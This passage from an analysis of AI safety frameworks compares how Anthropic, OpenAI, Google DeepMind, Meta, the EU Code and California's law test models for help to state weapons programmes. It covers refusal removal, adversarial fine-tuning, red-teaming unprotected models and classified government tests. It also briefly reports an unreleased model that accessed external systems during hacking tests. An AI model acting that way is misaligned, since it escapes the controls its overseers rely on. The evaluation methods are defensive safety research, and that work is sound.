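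Help with finding suppliers would ease the shortage of materials itself. Anthropic's report includes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for equipment covered by European export controls. The goods were not nuclear, but a nuclear programme also has to buy controlled equipment without attracting attention. Allison and Herzog think AI might also make some nuclear work less visible to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring the use of machine learning to analyse satellite images and inspection data, though CSIS warns that commercial AI may improve faster than the agency can adopt it.

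## What policies require and which tests only governments can run

To find out how much a model would help a state, an evaluator would have to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it, and compare specialists who have it with specialists who don't. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to do any of this. They publish policies, called safety frameworks, on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find any.

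### How Anthropic's threshold for states changed

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help states' weapons programmes, according to its online list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It called the threshold CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has rewritten it twice since. The table compares versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

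| Version | Whom the model would help | Weapons | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Substantial help, such as designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Significant help with making or obtaining the weapons and using them |
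| 3.4, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | Chemical and biological, with potential damage like that of COVID-19 or worse | Replacing a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

The threshold is now called CB-2, and its latest wording dates from May 2026. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but it changes what would count. Under the 2025 wording, a model could have reached the threshold by making an existing programme much faster, whereas now it has to replace an expert the team lacks. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on new biological weapons. That would have been direct evidence that the model had reached CBRN-4, but it is much weaker evidence that it has reached CB-2.

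A state programme could still count as a "well-resourced team". But Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities, and a national weapons programme could have far more. Nuclear weapons no longer have their own threshold, but the required level of harm is lower than it was in February.

Anthropic now mentions states in a different threshold, for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as weapons development. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that the models would not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even users backed by top-tier states. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which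 it finds easier to measure.

The rewording also affects how well Anthropic plans to guard its weights. In 2025, its ASL-3 security standard excluded hackers who worked for states and specifically targeted the company. Anthropic said further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. It expected a model that reached CBRN-4 to need the next standard, ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states. For a model that reaches CB-2, it now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that the whole industry move to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

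### What Anthropic no longer promises to test

Anthropic's rules on how to test have become looser. Its first policy, from 2023, included figures such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below each threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to match the efforts it expected from adversaries, because it thought the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

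Anthropic's 2025 policy still required evaluators to assume that someone might steal the weights, and therefore to test models without safety mechanisms. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompting.

A footnote limited the future improvements evaluators had to consider to those a moderately resourced group could make. Anthropic defined this as excluding large amounts of custom infrastructure and the use of confidential information. A state weapons programme may well have both, so although the policy named state programmes as a concern, it did not require evaluators to account for some of their main advantages.

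The July 2026 policy does not require tests without safeguards or simulated fine-tuning. Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months that includes its evidence about what its models can do. It also promises significant effort to investigate the case that they are dangerous. Evaluators can therefore change their methods as models change, but outsiders have less to hold the company to.

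Anthropic still runs helpful-only tests in practice. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tested several helpful-only snapshots as well as safeguarded ones. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic considered all their scores. It also found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one AI research task. Anthropic could stop the helpful-only tests without breaking its policy, although readers of its reports would probably notice.

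### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities. Its "High" level is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The fixed date stops the threshold from drifting upwards as other AI models improve. But the comparison is of little use for judging how much a model would help a state, whose specialists had much more than public tools in 2021.

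OpenAI's 2025 framework is firmer on testing than Anthropic's current one. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available scaffolds. It also calls for tests to reflect the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. The gpt-oss experiment followed this approach. OpenAI might not run a fine-tuning test on a closed model, because it doesn't plan to release the weights, even though a state could later steal them.

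OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines cyber risk more broadly. It covers models that make attacks much more damaging as well as those that let more people carry them out, so it could apply to a model that helps a state's existing hackers. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

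Google DeepMind's definition of its critical levels implies testing without safeguards. The company's September 2025 framework defined the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by the help a model gives to actors with low to medium resources. A major state programme would not fit that description.

Meta has the most reason to simulate fine-tuning when it publishes weights, but it did none for its report on Code World Model.

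### The EU Code and California's law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of evaluators than most of these frameworks do. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories have to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. If a scenario involves a state, the company's evaluators would have to try to match that state's abilities. But the company writes the scenarios, and a company that considers only novices and terrorists has a much easier standard to meet.

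METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into a working policy. The imaginary developer gives independent evaluators its most capable model versions, including some with minimal safety mitigations, and lets them see the models' reasoning. It doesn't have to do this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The example mentions access to model versions, which need not include a copy of the weights, so evaluators might be able to run a helpful-only model but not train it.

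METR's developer repeats its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. Repeating it would help evaluators keep up with new scaffolds and training methods.

California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches certain tasks, such as incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. Under the law, the developer chooses which tests to run, so it could meet this requirement by describing an approach that never involves a helpful-only model, fine-tuning or a state attacker.

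If standards bodies or leading companies came to treat adversarial fine-tuning as best practice, the law would require developers to explain how they incorporate it.

### Tests that need a government

A company can remove refusals, fine-tune on public data and buy more computing power by itself, but it needs a government's help for tests that depend on secret information.

**Classified questions** would show whether a model can already work out facts that governments keep secret. Suppose weapons scientists write 100 questions with classified answers, and a helpful-only model trained on public data gets eight right. That would suggest public information is enough to work out some of those secrets. The scientists could then give the model relevant documents and see how far the score rises. Companies can't write such a test because they don't know the answers. US law also treats nuclear weapon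 design information as secret from the moment someone produces it, so a company that tried to write one could end up with material it isn't allowed to hold.

Weapons experts with security clearances could supply the comparison group that company trials have lacked. One team would work on a problem with their usual colleagues and records, and a similar team would also have the model. The difference between their results would directly estimate how much the model helps an established programme. Such experts are scarce, though, and a trial large enough to give a clear result would take many of them away from their normal work.

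**Fine-tuning on restricted data** would measure the part of a state's advantage that outsiders are least able to imitate. It would also let evaluators check forecasts based on harmless archives, such as the pottery records described earlier. Evaluators could give the model only a small part of the restricted data to represent a state that is just starting out. Without some adjustment like this, a test at an American weapons laboratory would mostly show what a mature nuclear programme could gain.

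The United States already has what it needs to begin such tests. Los Alamos has o3's weights on a classified network, along with specialists and decades of records. There seems to be no public account of anyone there measuring how much those records improve the model's performance on weapons problems.

### What governments are known to have tested

The National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not run its own evaluations of these risks or publish the agency's results. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gave the company only high-level measures and guidance. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers fine-tuned the models or what kind of attacker they had in mind.

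CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with Anthropic on biology red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 aimed at the ASL-4 level and assessed the model's hacking ability, according to Anthropic's system card. The card also lists testing by AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, as part of a study of whether the model behaves as intended. By default, the card's results refer to the final public version of the model.

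Both institutes have tested models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given them versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. This was meant to help improve the safeguards, since testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then try to get it past the defences. AISI later tested the two Astra models without safeguards too, while CAISI, in its tests of GLM-5.2, removed only the closed models' filters.

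AISI has also taken an interest in what happens when attackers alter a model. Four people affiliated with it co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, which calls tampering tests necessary for evaluating the real-world risks of open-weight models. The review also cites an earlier AISI overview of safeguards that covers such tests. But AISI's published capability results mostly come from running models with better tools or more computing power, and don't show what a state could achieve by training a model on its own data.

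### What such tests would cost

A realistic test of the worst case requires building the model that evaluators are worried about. A model fine-tuned on weapons records would be helpful-only, unusually skilled at weapons work, and would contain secrets that users might be able to extract. Anyone who stole its weights would avoid much of the work of making such a model, and could learn things that are not in their own archives.

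Evaluators would need very good security, and Anthropic doesn't think any frontier developer can keep out the most capable states. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that even its ASL-3 standard would require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. An independent testing organisation might have only a few dozen employees. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would legally require anyone who gets access to a model with reduced safeguards to have protections that match the danger.

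The model itself could also cause damage during a test. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests, eWeek reports. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A government could run its tests on a network with no internet connection, but that network would still need to resemble the real systems a hacker would attack.

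Evaluators can reduce these dangers by testing the model with retrieval from the archive before fine-tuning it, because they can disconnect the archive afterward without leaving a new dangerous model behind. If retrieval takes the model past the danger threshold, they don't need to fine-tune it. If it doesn't, they could fine-tune a copy, test it and destroy it, but then they couldn't repeat the test later with a better scaffold.

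A second drawback is that the public might learn very little. The government might withhold details because other states could learn from them which problems AI can help them solve. It might also keep quiet if it found that a model greatly helped its own weapons scientists, so that it could use the model itself. Officials could still use an unpublished adverse result to decide how well a company should protect the model's weights.

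Developers may also refuse to hand over weights, which are their most valuable property and could leak. Classified data can't go to an ordinary company data centre, so either the weights have to move to a government network or the company has to build a secure facility. OpenAI has delivered weights to Los Alamos, so moving them is possible when a company is willing. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses shows how easily that cooperation can break down. Anthropic proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, but doesn't mention handing over weights. It also suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluators' job.

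A government can still start with open-weight models. It could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 today and test either on classified data without asking the developer. The result would be directly useful because every other state can download the same model.

### What a public report should disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. One problem they describe is that companies sometimes report only results from safeguarded models.

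Their checklist covers much of what a reader would need to judge how far a state could exceed the reported score:

| What to disclose | Why it matters for a state | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early snapshot may be weaker than the final model | The exact version tested |
| Refusal rate | Refusals can hide ability | The safeguards active during testing, but no separate item for the rate |
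| Training budget and data | A state could train for longer and on better material | A sufficiently detailed description of elicitation |
| Tools and run-time compute | A state could build better software and make more attempts | The same description, plus results under other test conditions |
| Assumed actor | A result for novices may not apply to specialists | The threat model the test is relevant to |

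A report on the gap for states should be more specific than the checklist requires. In an invented example, a developer reports that its final model refused 0.3% of 2,000 test questions after its safeguards were removed. Ten engineers spent six weeks and $400,000 fine-tuning the model on 8,000 public examples, and each attempt had a browser, a terminal and 50 million tokens. The developer assumed the attacker was a criminal group without a laboratory or secret records. A reader could then see that the test left out a state's archives, experiments and years of work, though not how much they would add.

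McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers what results would have changed their conclusions, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how they expect performance to change in the near future. These answers would help readers judge OpenAI's finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold, because METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria.

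The standard grades how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough description of a weak test could score well. It covers benchmarks but offers only preliminary guidance on trials that measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 depended heavily on such trials and on expert red-teaming.

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. This could also work for classified tests. Without publishing the questions or the score, a government laboratory might state which model version it received, whether it removed the refusals and trained the model on restricted data, and whether the result crossed a threshold set beforehand. Readers in other countries would have to trust that government, unless an allied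 institute had repeated the test.
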